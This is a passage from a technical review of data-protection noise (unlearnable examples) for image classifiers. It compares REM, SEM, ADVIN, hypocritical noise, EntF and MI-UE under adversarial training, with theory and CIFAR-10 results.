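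A linear model shows why the noise step might not need the worst-case change. Suppose the model's score for the correct class is $w\cdot x$ and a higher score means a lower loss. The worst change of size $r_c$ lowers the score by $r_c\sum_j|w_j|$, whatever noise the protector has added, so the best noise at each pixel value is $r_p\operatorname{sign}(w_j)$ with or without that change. The crafting radius can affect the noise only through the weights $w$, which adversarial training alters. In a deep network, the worst-case change depends on the noise, so including it can change the direction of the noise step, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the new direction is a bad one.

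Their own method, stable error-minimising noise (SEM), keeps the adversarially trained crafting model but draws the changes in the noise step uniformly at random between $-r_c$ and $r_c$. They argue that the worst-case changes in REM are too similar, so the noise adapts to them and fails when the trainer's search produces others. Random changes are more varied, and SEM is faster because they need no search.

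The choice of search in REM strongly affects the result, which fits this account. Accuracy was 48.16% with projected gradient descent and 40.95% with a cruder single-step attack, which therefore gave better protection. A search that adapts its own step size and usually finds higher losses gave much worse protection (80.87%), so approximating the worst case more accurately did not produce better noise.

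Liu and colleagues also saved crafting models and noise at several stages of a REM run and measured how well each withstood worst-case changes. The crafting model's robustness had a correlation of 0.96 with the eventual protection, and the noise's robustness had a correlation of −0.59. These correlations are weaker evidence than the ablation, because everything saved from one run changes with time and would tend to correlate anyway.

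Fang and colleagues argue instead that REM's crafting model is not robust at all, because with $r_c<r_p$ the images it trains on are essentially those of ordinary error-minimising noise. If so, removing the adversarial update from the crafting model should have made little difference, but in the ablation it raised accuracy from 46.72% to 88.28%. Fang and colleagues' plot of the crafting process does show, however, that REM's model learns a substantial amount about clean photographs, which the protector wants to avoid.

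Fang and colleagues compute the noise by plain loss minimisation on an adversarially trained crafting model, which is nearly the variant that scored 37.90% for Liu and colleagues. They also add a penalty that pushes the crafting model's predictions on clean images towards equal probability for every class. With a crafting radius of 4/255, the resulting noise held ResNet-18 to 15.38% at a training radius of 2/255 and 23.12% at 4/255, better than SEM's 21.68% and 31.92%. The two groups disagree about why REM works, but both drop the worst-case change from the noise step. Fang and colleagues' algorithm also has no averaging over transformations, so averaging may be necessary only when the noise step includes a worst-case search.

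### The cliff

Most of these experiments stop at a training radius of half the protection radius, where the protection still holds. Zhu and colleagues tested larger training radii on CIFAR-10, with a protection radius of 8/255.

| Training radius | Clean data | REM | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.45 | 22.94 | 14.78 |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 30.64 | 19.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 39.45 | 29.77 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 81.91 | 86.82 |
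| 8/255 | 85.10 | 85.99 | 85.99 |

SEM loses nearly all of its effect when the training radius increases from 4/255 to 6/255, and accuracy rises by 57 points. REM is weaker than SEM at 4/255 but slightly more effective at 6/255. Zhu and colleagues summarise this as a rule that such methods work only when the training radius is less than half the protection radius.

Their table fits the rule but cannot show why it holds. Protectors usually set the crafting radius to half the protection radius, following Fu and colleagues, who recommended this because it gave the most consistent protection across training radii. The cliff might therefore sit near half the protection radius because of the geometry, or because protectors put the crafting radius there.

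The sweeps by Fu and colleagues (for REM) and Liu and colleagues (for SEM) vary the two radii separately, which allows a test. The next table gives the training radius, in units of 1/255, at which ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 crosses 50%, estimated by linear interpolation between neighbouring measurements. An entry such as ">4" means accuracy was still below 50% at the largest radius tested.

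| Crafting radius ÷ protection radius | REM, noise 8/255 | SEM, noise 8/255 | REM, noise 16/255 | SEM, noise 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 1/8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 1/4 | 3.1 | >4 | 6.8 | >8 |
| 3/8 | >4 | 3.7 | >8 | >8 |
| 1/2 | >4 | >4 | >8 | >8 |

The training radius at which protection fails depends on both the crafting radius and the noise budget. With noise of 8/255, REM fails at 1.5/255 when crafted at zero and at 3.1/255 when crafted at 2/255. Raising the noise to 16/255 while still crafting at 2/255 moves the failure point to 5.4/255. Wherever the table shows the failure point, it lies somewhat above the crafting radius. SEM has one odd result at a training radius of 4/255, where noise crafted at 3/255 protected less well (62.09%) than noise crafted at 2/255 (35.63%), although Liu and colleagues averaged each figure over three runs.

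So the half-radius rule describes noise made with the usual settings, and a protector who crafts at a smaller radius loses protection well before half. It is less clear whether crafting at 6/255 with noise of 8/255 would extend protection past a training radius of 6/255. The returns seem to diminish, since at a training radius of 4/255, REM with noise of 8/255 did no better when crafted at 4/255 than at 3/255 (48.16% and 47.51%). As the crafting radius approaches the protection radius, the worst-case change can undo more of the noise, until there is nothing left to gain under the inequality above.

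The trainer's guarantee begins only when the training radius equals the noise radius, so the noise can in principle still work when the training radius is more than half the noise radius. A newer method by Zhu and colleagues, which does not use REM's objective, still limits accuracy to 45.55% at a training radius of 6/255.

The dataset also affects how well the noise works. Liu and colleagues used noise of 8/255 to protect a small face-recognition set with ten people and 1,020 training photographs. At a training radius of 4/255, a network trained on clean photographs recognised 50.56% of new ones. Ordinary error-minimising noise cut that to 19.72%, even though it is not designed to withstand adversarial training, and SEM cut it to 11.11%. The test set has only 180 photographs, so small differences mean little, but the 30-point drop from ordinary noise is large. Noise that adversarial training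 easily overcomes with 50,000 images may remain effective when the trainer has few images.

### Larger noise with a consistent wrong target

A protector can also use more noise. Wang and colleagues, whose loss curves for error-minimising noise came up earlier, compared ways of making adversarial poisons and arrived at a method they call adversarially inducing noise (ADVIN). It is designed for a protection radius of 32/255, four times the usual limit. They argue that images keep their meaning under noise this large, which is a weaker requirement than the noise being imperceptible.

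A comparison at 32/255 determined the choice of crafting model. Noise computed from an ordinarily trained model had almost no effect on adversarial training, while noise from an adversarially trained model cut robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%. Adversarial training discards non-robust features, so the poison has to consist of robust ones.

The target class also matters. Wang and colleagues found that the noise worked when it pushed every image of a class towards the same wrong class, as in targeted adversarial poisons. It failed when it pushed each image towards a random class, the class the model scored as least likely, or the most easily confused class.

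ADVIN combines both findings and trains the crafting model from scratch. The protector alternates between pushing the images towards their target classes and adversarially training the model to assign the target labels to the pushed images. The protector stops when the model assigns the target labels to 99% of these images, which usually takes less than one pass through the data. Starting from scratch matters because the trainer's network will also start from scratch, on poisoned data.

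The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with all noise at 32/255.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.14 | 51.71 |
| Adversarial poisons | 78.83 | 47.89 |
| Error-minimising noise | 73.42 | 13.34 |
| ADVIN | 56.52 | 0.57 |

A network trained on ADVIN data reached more than 95% robust accuracy on its training images, compared with about 70% for a network trained on clean data. Someone monitoring only that number would think the training had gone unusually well.

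These figures come from a training radius of 8/255, a quarter of the protection radius. Wang and colleagues also trained at other radii:

| Training radius | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, ADVIN | Robust accuracy, clean data | Robust accuracy, ADVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62 | 18.05 | 29.26 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 90.17 | 22.16 | 41.05 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 85.14 | 56.52 | 51.71 | 0.57 |
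| 16/255 | 67.94 | 67.36 | 52.54 | 44.25 |
| 32/255 | 34.50 | 32.53 | 29.38 | 27.83 |

Measured by clean accuracy, ADVIN stops protecting data before the training radius reaches half of its 32/255 protection radius. Clean accuracy crosses 50% at a training radius of about 7/255, or 23% of the protection radius, and at 16/255 the noise lowers it by less than a point. REM protects better at 8/255 with half as much noise, limiting clean accuracy to 36.37%. ADVIN's distinctive effect is on robust accuracy, which is near zero at 8/255 even though the network classifies more than half of the clean images correctly.

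Adversarial training at a radius of 16/255 recovers almost all the accuracy it can, but at that radius the network reaches only about 68% even on clean CIFAR-10 data. If the protector can accept noise as large as 32/255, the trainer must choose between a poisoned model and one with mediocre accuracy.

ADVIN's 17-point advantage over error-minimising noise may partly reflect a weak version of that noise, since implementations and training schedules differ between studies. At the same training radius of 8/255, Fu and colleagues measured 64.71% accuracy on error-minimising noise of only 16/255, which is lower than the 73.42% here with noise twice as large. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, error-minimising noise lowered clean accuracy more than ADVIN did (58.54% against 63.88%).

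### Leaving the per-pixel budget

The most recent successor, *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gets its protection from a colour shift that the per-pixel radius does not measure. The method adds pixel noise of up to 8/255 that pushes each class towards another, then shifts the red, green and blue channels of every image by three amounts that are the same for the whole class. Visual similarity scores, rather than a per-pixel limit, keep the colour shift from becoming too obvious.

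The comparison covers only one adversarial-training setting, so it cannot show at which setting the protection collapses. On ResNet-18, adversarial training reached 24.96% accuracy on the combined pixel noise and colour shift, against 32.43% for SEM and 59.12% for REM. The gap was much wider on VGG-19, at 21.72% against 65.03% for SEM and 63.54% for REM. The colour shift provides nearly all the protection. In a separate test on ResNet-18, accuracy was 77.50% with the pixel noise alone, 28.96% with the colour shift alone and 24.41% with both.

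Like the one-pixel shortcut, the colour shift can exceed what the trainer's search is allowed to undo, so the ratio of the two radii is no longer meaningful. But the trainer can remove the shift in other ways, because it consists of only three numbers per class. Normalising each image's colour channels before JPEG compression raised accuracy to 67.97%, from 28.88% with compression alone.

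## Hypocritical noise: accuracy returns but robustness does not

REM and SEM stop lowering clean accuracy well before the training radius reaches the protection radius. But people usually choose adversarial training because they want a model that withstands small, deliberate changes to its test images, and clean accuracy doesn't measure that. In their 2022 paper, Tao and colleagues showed that a protector can raise a model's clean accuracy and lower its robust accuracy with the same noise. They call noise with this purpose a stability attack. The protector's aim becomes

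$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r_p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{clean test data}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r_a}\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta^*$ are the parameters that the trainer obtains from the noisy images and $r_a$ is the attack radius, the largest change that an attacker may make to a test image. The experiments below use 8/255 for both $r_a$ and $r_p$ unless stated otherwise.

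### Strengthening features that already point to the right class

Tao and colleagues propose hypocritical noise. The protector trains a crafting model, freezes it, and changes each image within the protection radius to lower the model's loss on the correct label. The name comes from the group's earlier paper, *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020), which studied changes to test images that make a model correctly classify images it would otherwise get wrong, which hides its mistakes.

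Error-minimising noise also lowers the loss, but its crafting model learns from the noisy images and can build up patterns that no photograph contains. The crafting model for hypocritical noise learns from clean photographs, so the noise strengthens features they already have. Adversarially training this model for 10 epochs at a crafting radius of 2/255 lowered the trainer's robust accuracy more than the other radii tested. A plausible reason is that a model from standard training relies on features too fragile to survive the trainer's search, while a very robust model hardly uses the weak features the protector wants to strengthen.

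### What the thresholding formula predicts

In the toy problem, hypocritical noise adds the protection radius to the mean of each feature, including the strong one. The soft-thresholding rule then gives a feature with clean mean $\mu_i$ the weight

$$w_i=\max(\mu_i+r_p-r_t,\ 0).$$

When the two radii are equal, they cancel and the weight is $\mu_i$, so adversarial training produces exactly the classifier that standard training would have learned from clean data. The weak features, whose clean mean is $\eta$, get zero weight only when $r_t$ reaches $r_p+\eta$. Tao and colleagues prove both results for linear classifiers.

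The next table uses the same parameter values as before ($\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.01$, 10,000 weak features and $r_p=0.02$). It gives the percent accuracy on clean data without an attack and under an attack of radius 0.02.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 26.4 |
| 0.01 | 91.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.02 | 92.1 | 49.4 |
| 0.025 | 91.0 | 66.5 |
| 0.03 | 84.1 | 83.6 |

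Adversarial training at 0.02 on clean data gives 84.1% clean and 83.6% robust accuracy. Under the same training, adding hypocritical noise raises clean accuracy by eight points but lowers robust accuracy to about chance. The attacker can lower the combined weak feature $B$ by 2, which wipes out the combined signal of $A$ and $B$. Noise that pushes features towards the wrong class does not cause this loss of robustness here, because a training radius of 0.02 removes the weak features.

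### Why twice the protection radius is always enough

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the clean image and the protector raises it to 108. A trainer who searches within 8 of the raised value covers 100 to 116. At test time, an attacker who starts from a clean image can move such a pixel anywhere from 92 to 108, so the trainer's search misses the lower half of the attacker's range. Searching within 16 covers 92 to 124, which includes the whole range.

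The general argument uses the triangle inequality. If the protector's noise $\delta_i$ has size at most $r_p$ and the attacker's change $\delta$ has size at most $r_a$, the attacked clean image $x_i+\delta$ differs from the released image $x_i+\delta_i$ by $\delta-\delta_i$, whose size is at most $r_a+r_p$. A search of that radius therefore includes every image the attacker could produce, and

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r_p+r_a}\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i+\delta),y_i\big)\ \ge\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le r_a}\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

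Tao and colleagues state the inequality for $r_a=r_p$, where $r_a+r_p$ is twice the protection radius. Setting $r_a=0$ gives the earlier guarantee for clean accuracy. The inequality holds for any data and any noise within the protection radius.

As before, the bound helps only if the trainer can achieve a low adversarial loss at the larger radius. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports 32.68% robust accuracy at 16/255 for a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images at that radius. With accuracy like that, the bound would guarantee robustness at 8/255 for only about a third of the images.

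### Equal radii on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 images with several kinds of noise, each limited to 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is harder to withstand than projected gradient descent alone. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
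|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| Error-minimising noise | 83.67 | 47.25 |
| NTGA | 82.99 | 45.36 |
| Adversarial poisons | 77.35 | 46.13 |
| Hypocritical noise | 88.07 | 35.44 |
| Hypocritical noise, averaged over transformations | 87.60 | 32.79 |
| REM | 85.63 | 33.09 |

Hypocritical noise raised clean accuracy by almost six points and cut robust accuracy by more than eleven. The standard deviations were about one point, so chance doesn't explain either change. Error-minimising noise left both accuracies intact.

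REM damaged robustness about as much as hypocritical noise did, although Fu and colleagues designed it to lower clean accuracy. The sharp drop in REM's protection is therefore only in its effect on clean accuracy. With averaging, hypocritical noise leads REM by only 0.3 points under AutoAttack, which is within the spread between runs, and REM did more damage under two of the other attacks Tao and colleagues tried, although they call their noise reliably more effective. Hypocritical noise has a clearer advantage in speed, since it took 36 minutes to make and REM took 22.5 hours. Both methods use an adversarially trained crafting model, which probably explains why their noise survives the trainer's search for adversarial perturbations.

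The pattern held on three other datasets. Tiny-ImageNet is a 200-class collection of small photographs.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, hypocritical | Robust accuracy, clean data | Robust accuracy, hypocritical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.95 | 96.06 | 50.50 | 35.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 | 62.22 | 24.30 | 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34 | 55.92 | 18.54 | 12.53 |

The result also held when the group crafted the noise on ResNet-18 and trained five other networks on data containing it. Robust accuracy under projected gradient descent fell by 12 to 14 points for each network, including DenseNet-121, where REM had barely lowered clean accuracy.

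The toy problem overstates the effect. In it, noise of 8/255 completely cancels a training radius of 8/255. If that held for the real network, the result would match standard training on clean data, with 94.23% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Instead, training at 8/255 on data with hypocritical noise gave 88.07% clean accuracy and 37.61% robust accuracy under projected gradient descent. This is close to the result of training at 4/255 on clean data in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, which was 90.17% clean accuracy and 41.05% robust accuracy at 8/255. The noise therefore had roughly the same effect as halving the training radius, though the two groups' training and attacks differ.

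### Checking that the network learned non-robust features

A network that relies more on non-robust features should have higher clean accuracy and lower robustness, and Tao and colleagues tested for this reliance directly. For each training image, they picked a class at random, changed the image slightly until the adversarially trained network favoured that class, and labelled the image with it. About nine in ten of these labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images can do well on ordinary test images only by learning the non-robust features that the adversarially trained network uses to recognise each class.

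The new network reached 56.77% accuracy on clean test images with features from the network trained on hypocritical data, and 27.46% with features from the one trained on clean data. The noise had therefore caused the first of these networks to learn far more features that were useful but fragile, despite adversarial training.

### A larger radius restores robustness

Tao and colleagues varied the training radius between 8/255 and 16/255. Robust accuracy was highest, at 48.63%, with a radius of 14/255, or 1.75 times the protection radius. Clean accuracy at that radius was 80.00%. Two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, worked best at 12/255 and 14/255, where they reached robust accuracies of 47.83% and 47.67%, respectively. Four methods that changed the images but kept the radius at 8/255 helped less, and the best of them, Gaussian smoothing, reached 40.07%.

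The remedy slightly beats the 46.99% from clean data at 8/255, but this doesn't mean that the noise helped, because the gap is small relative to the spread between runs and the radius was tuned only for the noisy data. In the toy problem, the required radius is $r_p+\eta$, which suggests an $\eta$ of about 6/255. Real images have features of many strengths, however, so this value only summarises where the trade-off happened to be best.

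The best radius therefore depends on the trainer's goal. On hypocritical data, clean accuracy was 75.92% with standard training, 88.07% with adversarial training at 8/255 and 80.00% at 14/255. A trainer who wants only accuracy has no reason to exceed the protection radius, which is also where accuracy peaks in the toy problem. Robustness at 8/255 requires a much larger radius and loses about eight points of clean accuracy. If the model needs to withstand only 2/255, a radius of at most 10/255 is needed for the guarantee.

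Hypocritical noise is also hard to notice, because a trainer who checks only clean accuracy sees an improvement. ADVIN damages robustness more, but it also lowers clean accuracy, which a trainer could notice.

### Limits of the attack and the remedy

Tao and colleagues list three drawbacks of the larger radius. It lowers clean accuracy, finding the right value takes many slow training runs, and training at large radii may need much more data. Their comparison of radii also relies on robust accuracy on clean test images, which a trainer who holds only the noisy images can't measure.

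The attack is designed for a protector who can alter the whole training set. With a fifth of the images left clean, robust accuracy under projected gradient descent was 43.66%, compared with 37.99% for training on the clean fifth alone and 50.63% for a fully clean set. The noisy images added about 45% as much robustness as clean ones would have, and they raised clean accuracy from 70.99% to 88.30%. With four fifths of the images clean, robust accuracy was 50.56%, almost the same as for the fully clean set.

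Hypocritical noise is also a poor choice for making data unusable. Under standard training, it lowered clean accuracy only to 75.92%, compared with 22.72% for error-minimising noise in the same experiment.

### Later tests

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues independently confirm that REM harms robustness after clean accuracy has returned, although they did not test hypocritical noise. They made REM noise of 8/255 with a crafting radius of 4/255 and trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at four radii. They measured robust accuracy at each model's training radius, so the attack gets stronger down the table.

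| Training radius | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, REM | Robust accuracy, clean data | Robust accuracy, REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.78 | 51.42 | 67.22 | 31.93 |
| 8/255 | 81.45 | 83.68 | 50.47 | 37.92 |
| 12/255 | 72.26 | 74.08 | 40.03 | 36.97 |
| 16/255 | 62.01 | 63.58 | 32.68 | 31.82 |

At 8/255, clean accuracy was two points higher with REM than without it, while robust accuracy was more than twelve points lower. The loss of robustness shrank to three points at 12/255 and less than one at 16/255. These figures use the best test result from any point in training, so they favor the trainer. The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-100, where REM lowered robust accuracy by only 1.4 points at 8/255.

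Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, reran hypocritical noise with the original crafting radius of 2/255 and found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell as the protection radius grew. This supports the direction of the 2022 result, but their training radius was 4/255, so they did not repeat the comparison at equal radii.

*Deferred Poisoning* (2024) describes a different kind of noise that also leaves validation accuracy normal but makes the model fragile. Accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks fell from 50% to 42%. The poisoned model also became more vulnerable to random noise in its test images, which can occur without an attacker.

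## Noise that still lowers accuracy when the radii are equal

When the trainer searches as far as the protector has moved each image, hypocritical noise harms only robustness, but some other noise lowers clean accuracy. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, challenged what they saw as a consensus that adversarial training is safe once the training radius matches the protection radius. With both radii at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their noise cut clean accuracy by 13.31 points, about seven times as much as earlier methods did.

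Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because it promises little when the adversarial loss on the released images is high.

### Entangled features

Wen and colleagues call their method entangled-feature noise (EntF). The protector first adversarially trains a reference model on clean images, with a radius of 4/255 in the example commands of Wen and colleagues' published code. The reference model has to be robust because adversarial training discards the fragile features that an ordinary model uses, as Wang and colleagues found when they designed ADVIN.

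The protector then runs every clean image through the reference model and records the output $g(x)$ of its second-to-last layer, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the class scores. The average of these outputs over a class $c$ is the centre $\mu_c$ of that class. Finally, the protector changes each image by up to 8/255 in one of two ways, which *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes as follows:

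$$\text{push: }\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r_p}\big\|g(x_i+\delta_i)-\mu_{y_i}\big\|,\qquad \text{pull: }\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le r_p}\big\|g(x_i+\delta_i)-\mu_{c_i}\big\|.$$

Pushing moves the image away from the centre of its own class $y_i$, and pulling moves it towards the centre of the nearest other class $c_i$. Suppose the features form a line, with cats centred at 0 and dogs at 4, and the noise can move an image by 1. A cat at 1 ends up at 2 either way, halfway to the dogs. A cat at −1 goes to −2 when pushed and to 0 when pulled. Pushing therefore scatters a class in all directions, while pulling makes it overlap with its neighbours.

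Targeted adversarial poisons also move images towards a wrong class, but they move all the cat images towards the same one, which gives those images a new pattern in common. EntF has no such consistent target and is meant to make the classes harder to tell apart, so that the trainer's network learns less from each image.

The 13.31-point drop from protecting all 50,000 training images is as large as the drop from discarding 83% of them and training on only about 8,500 clean images. This is plausible because Fu and colleagues found that, at a training radius of 4/255, keeping only a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by about ten points. Wen and colleagues also report that the noise works at larger training radii, on networks it was not crafted for, and when it covers only part of the data.

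Zhu and colleagues measured a smaller effect. At 8/255, their network reached 75.72% accuracy when trained on EntF data and 85.10% when trained on clean data, a drop of 9.4 points. They don't say whether they pushed or pulled, and training details differ between groups. ResNet-18's accuracy at 8/255 varies between papers even on clean data, where Liu and colleagues, who crafted noise with linear classifiers, measured 80.59%. The drop from clean data within a single paper is therefore easier to compare than raw accuracy.

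EntF's main weakness is standard training, where the network in the same comparison reached 91.96% accuracy, only 2.5 points below clean data. It therefore protects data only against trainers who use adversarial training. At small training radii, EntF lowered accuracy by 10.6 points at 2/255 and 11.8 at 4/255, both more than at 8/255. Zhu and colleagues call it ineffective at these radii, but it looks weak only compared with methods such as SEM, which hold accuracy below 30%.

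### Why adversarial training can make a weakened signal worse

Most protective noise greatly lowers accuracy under standard training but barely lowers it under adversarial training. EntF shows the opposite pattern, and a variant of the toy problem suggests why. The variant keeps the strong feature $A$, with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and gives the other 10,000 features a mean of $0.015y$ on clean data. Both radii are 0.01. The protector's noise only weakens the 10,000 features, from $0.015y$ to $0.005y$, without adding a false feature or reversing a real one.

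The soft-thresholding rule gives the best linear classifier for each case. The table shows its accuracy on clean data, in percent.

| Training data | Standard training | Adversarial training at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.4 | 94.2 |
| Weakened features | 94.1 | 84.1 |

Under standard training the weakened features still point to the right class, so the classifier uses them, but it gives them too little weight and loses 2.3 points of accuracy. Adversarial training subtracts another 0.01 from each mean. This leaves 0.005 on clean data but nothing on the weakened data, so the classifier drops all 10,000 features and loses ten points to the noise, even though the training radius equals the protection radius. These losses are close to EntF's only because of the choice of parameters, but the same pattern appears whenever features are strong enough to survive adversarial training on clean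 data and too weak to survive it after the protector has reduced them.

With equal radii, the original image still lies inside the region that adversarial training searches for high loss. If the noise adds a false signal, a model that relies on that signal has a high loss on the original, so the search finds the original or an image with higher loss. But the original has a lower loss than the released image when the noise weakens a true signal, so the search moves away from the original and training never uses it.

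Theorem 1 holds in this example and is nearly tight. The classifier that uses only $A$ has 15.9% error on clean data, and an attacker with a radius of 0.01 can raise its error on the released data to 16.1%. Without the noise, the lowest adversarial error any linear classifier could reach at this radius would be 13.4%. The protector's noise therefore raises the lowest adversarial risk the trainer can achieve, which weakens the guarantee by the same amount.

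Standard and adversarial training depend on different features, so a protector can try to attack both kinds of feature. Wen and colleagues demonstrated hybrid noise that harms networks trained either way. The two kinds of noise share one budget, so any part of the 8/255 used to weaken a robust feature at a pixel cannot also be used to plant a fragile one there.

### Mutual Information Unlearnable Examples

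Zhu and colleagues tried to get both effects from a single objective. Their method, Mutual Information Unlearnable Examples (MI-UE), is based on their claim that effective noise always lowers the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and its features for the noisy copies. If the two sets of features share little information, what the network learns from the noisy images should transfer poorly to clean ones.

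Write $Z=g(x)$ for the features of a clean image and $Z'=g(x+\delta)$ for those of its noisy copy. Mutual information is the uncertainty, or entropy, of $Z'$ minus the entropy that remains for someone who already knows $Z$:

$$I(Z,Z')=H(Z')-H(Z'\mid Z).$$

Neither entropy is easy to compute for a deep network, so Zhu and colleagues add an assumption. For every class $Y$, the noisy features must be close to a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma_Y$, where "close" means that a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most $\epsilon$. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its covariance and the number of features $d$, which leads to their Theorem 5.1:

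$$I(Z,Z')\le \frac d2\log(2\pi e)+\frac12\,\mathbb E_Y\big[\log\det\Sigma_Y\big]+H(Z'\mid Z)+\mathbb E_Y[C_Y]\sqrt\epsilon .$$

The first term is a constant, and the last corrects for the distribution not being exactly Gaussian. Zhu and colleagues also treat $H(Z'\mid Z)$ as a constant. That leaves $\log\det\Sigma_Y$, which shrinks as the features of a class cluster more tightly, so they conclude that the protector should make each class as compact as possible.

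The argument has gaps. The published theorem adds $H(Z'\mid Z)$, although the definition and the proof both subtract it, and that term also changes with the noise. If the noise halved every noisy feature, $\frac12\log\det\Sigma_Y$ and $H(Z'\mid Z)$ would both fall by $d\ln 2$, leaving the mutual information unchanged. Compact classes therefore don't guarantee low mutual information. The factor $C_Y$ also grows logarithmically as the lowest density of the features falls, and it becomes infinite if that density reaches zero, as it does in the tails of most distributions. The theorem is better read as motivation for a loss function than as proof that the loss works.

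For image $j$ in a batch, the main part of that loss is

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\neq y_j}\exp(z_j\cdot z_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}\exp(z_j\cdot z_k/\tau)}\right),$$

where $z_j\cdot z_k$ is the similarity of the features of two noisy images and $\tau=0.1$. The numerator adds up the similarities to images of other classes and the denominator those to images of the same class. Consider a frog with one other frog and one truck in its batch. If its similarity is 0.6 to the frog and 0.5 to the truck, the fraction is $e^{-1}\approx0.37$ and the loss is 0.31. Raising the similarity to the other frog to 0.9 cuts the fraction to $e^{-4}\approx0.018$ and the loss to 0.018. A second part of the loss, with a weight of 0.1, shortens the Euclidean distances between features. It contributes little. Without it, ResNet-18's accuracy after standard training on CIFAR-10 was 10.09% instead of 9.95%,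 while leaving out the similarity part raised accuracy to 51.65%.

The rest of the procedure resembles the one for error-minimising noise, except that the noise update lowers the new loss, in ten steps of 0.2/255. On CIFAR-10 the procedure runs for 100 epochs and takes about 3.6 hours.

The next table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, with noise of 8/255.

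| Training radius | Clean data | EntF | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.45 | 91.96 | 9.95 |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 81.38 | 17.39 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 77.95 | 31.79 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 76.84 | 45.55 |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 75.72 | 70.56 |

MI-UE reduces accuracy to chance under standard training. It still lowers accuracy by 42 points at an adversarial training radius of 6/255, where REM and SEM have almost stopped working, and by 14.5 points when the training radius equals the noise radius. The protection fades gradually as the training radius grows, though accuracy jumps by 25 points in the last step. Zhu and colleagues report this sweep only for CIFAR-10 with noise of 8/255. They also made MI-UE noise at budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, but published accuracies for these only under standard training, where all were near chance. It is an open question whether the resistance to adversarial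 training scales with the noise budget.

It is surprising that MI-UE works under adversarial training, because its crafting model is never trained on worst-case changes. The experiments by Wang and colleagues on ADVIN and the ablation of REM both suggested that the crafting model had to be robust. MI-UE may work because it leaves more room between classes. The gradient for error-minimising noise fades once the correct class wins by a comfortable margin, but MI-UE's similarity loss keeps rewarding tighter classes and wider gaps, and a wider gap takes a larger change to cross. One could test this directly by measuring how far the trainer's search has to move a noisy image before a network that relies on the noise misclassifies it.

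### How far mutual information explains the damage

The evidence for the mutual-information account is mixed. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on each kind of noise and compared its drop in accuracy relative to clean data with its drop in mutual information. The rank correlation between the two was 0.78. Linear separability had a much lower rank correlation with the accuracy drop, at 0.03 when measured on the noise alone and 0.28 when measured on the noisy images.

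The correlation of 0.78 covers ten kinds of noise, including random noise, which has no effect, and MI-UE, which is optimised to lower mutual information. These two rank last and first for reducing both mutual information and accuracy, which raises the correlation. For the eight earlier methods alone it is 0.57, and with only eight methods, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in seven. Autoregressive noise lowered mutual information the most of the eight, but four of the others reduced accuracy more.

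An experiment that intervened on the mutual information gives better support. Zhu and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it and penalised that estimate while crafting older kinds of noise. With the penalty, error-minimising noise held accuracy to 15.62% instead of 24.17%, and adversarial poisons held it to 10.01% instead of 11.21%. The penalty lowered the estimated mutual information in both cases. It may also have changed the noise in other ways, but the results at least show that crafting the noise to lower the estimate also made it stronger.

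Mutual information also fell further in the deeper networks, which the noise harms more. Error-minimising noise lowered accuracy by 7 points and mutual information by 0.037 for a linear classifier, compared with 70 points and 0.072 for ResNet-18. Part of the gap in accuracy loss is unavoidable, because the linear classifier scores only 39.13% on clean images and can lose only about 29 points before reaching chance.

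The account fits least well under adversarial training. With error-minimising noise, adversarial training restores accuracy but not mutual information, so the same loss of information can accompany a very large drop in accuracy or almost none. Among adversarially trained networks, MI-UE has the largest loss of mutual information, at 0.092, compared with 0.064 to 0.073 for the other methods. But random noise, which didn't lower accuracy under adversarial training, already accounts for 0.052. EntF would be the natural test, since it is the only other method in the comparison that lowers accuracy much at 8/255, but Zhu and colleagues left it out of their estimates for adversarial training.

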